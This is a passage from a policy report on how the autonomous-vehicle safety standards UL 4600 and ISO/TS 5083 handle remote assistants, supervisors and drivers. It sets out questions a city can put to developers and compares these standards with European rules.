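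The city can't learn from the statement how many remote staff are on duty, how often they are wrong, or whether they can drive the vehicle safely. It also can't learn whether the developer treats its assistants' answers as advice or as part of the driving. Koopman and Widen warn that companies whose main concern is compliance have a strong incentive to read a standard's definitions in whichever way burdens them least. The term "remote assistant" is an obvious candidate for such a reading, since a developer may take some credit in its safety argument for a person who advises the vehicle but none for a person who drives it.

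The city should therefore ask:

- Which edition does the claim refer to? Koopman says the standard allows a developer to keep using an older edition for a reasonable transition period, and the 2020 edition lacks the requirement on getting out on demand.
- Which requirements does the safety case not meet, and why?
- Does the item include the control room and its software?
- What may remote staff do, and which of those actions does the safety case take credit for?
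- Where is the separate argument for any remote driving or supervision, and who has checked it?
- What did the SPIs for remote staff show in the last quarter?

The developer may refuse to answer some of these questions. Waymo told Markey that the ratio of remote staff to vehicles, its operating manuals and detailed incident logs were confidential. UL 4600 allows a company to show such information to a regulator or buyer in confidence, but doesn't require the company to reveal it.

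Buyers and regulators can also set their own conditions. Uber (2025) has published safety guidelines for the companies whose vehicles it plans to offer, with a separate part on safe operations that covers vehicle operators, remote operators and remote assistance. Zoox operates under an NHTSA exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

### The gap where services depend on people

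The main objection to UL 4600 is that it provides the least guidance on the people current services depend on most. All seven companies that answered Markey employ remote staff. *When Stopping Fails* reports that many of the incidents it reviews seemed to need emergency responders, who had to get remote help or disable the automated driving by hand. A company with excellent vehicles and a badly run control room could conform to UL 4600. Exclusion c could also encourage companies to label their supervisors as assistants.

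Defenders of the standard can reply that it doesn't permit something merely by not mentioning it. A developer that can't count on a remote supervisor has to show that the vehicle is acceptably safe without one, which is harder than showing that a supervisor usually helps. They can add that UL expected later standards for particular products to adapt UL 4600 to specialised uses.

At least one specialist standard now covers remote staff directly. ISO 7856, *Intelligent transport systems — Remote support for low speed automated driving systems* (2025), applies to Level 4 passenger and delivery vehicles on predefined routes. According to ISO, it covers remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote driving. It would apply to the small delivery vehicle only if the vehicle kept to predefined routes and its top speed counted as low. It would not apply to a robotaxi that goes wherever its passengers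 ask.

European rules offer an option between saying nothing about remote operators and giving them full credit. *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that a manufacturer may make a remote operator part of its safety concept, but the vehicle must then have cameras that show the operator the passenger space and the surroundings. After a safe stop, the vehicle may move off only when its own checks, the operator or both confirm that the cause has gone. Motional's remote staff can't see inside the car, so the company would have to change that before relying on them under such a rule. The European approach at least makes manufacturers declare that they depend on the operator. But it is much easier to check that a vehicle has the required cameras than to check whether a tired operator would notice a passenger slumped in the back seat.

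The defenders' reply is convincing for remote supervisors, since a vehicle that needs one can't conform. It is weaker for harm caused by remote drivers, which the scope text also leaves out of the assessment. It is weaker still for assistants, whom the text doesn't mention. UL could narrow the gap with little effort by requiring every statement of conformance to list the remote roles left out of the assessment and the document that covers each one.

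### How ISO/TS 5083 treats the same people

In April 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*. On remote staff, it differs from UL 4600 mainly in where it draws the boundary. UL 4600 starts with a broad item and then excludes human driving and supervision. ISO/TS 5083 centers on the automated driving system itself, places people outside it, and has a clause for what the system needs from outside.

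That clause covers "external design, prerequisites and assumptions". Its examples include training for users, instructions for emergency responders, and the organisation of a robotaxi service or freight transport between hubs. Another clause covers how to verify and confirm these. ISO lists clearer treatment of requirements outside the driving system as one of the main changes from the 2020 report, which the specification replaced.

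For the delivery fleet, ISO's structure would let the developer record a requirement that the operating company answer a vehicle's question within 30 seconds, and then confirm that it does. UL 4600 has no obvious place for a requirement on remote staff, because the developer would first have to settle whether the assistant's work counts as driving. ISO's clause on confirming external aspects is only about a page long, however, so it can't give much detail on how to test whether people give correct answers. The developer would still need trials, thresholds and a fallback.

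Mudunuri and colleagues recommend using ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 together, which makes sense for remote staff. ISO/TS 5083 can list the vehicle's requirements for its operating company, while UL 4600 prevents the developer from using remote staff to excuse a weak detector.

ISO/TS 5083 doesn't cover safety during development either, so neither document covers road tests with safety drivers. According to ISO's final draft (2024), the specification also exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it came out. Many of the robotaxis and driverless trucks now on the road are probably exempt, so a buyer who wants their operators to follow the specification may have to require it in the contract.
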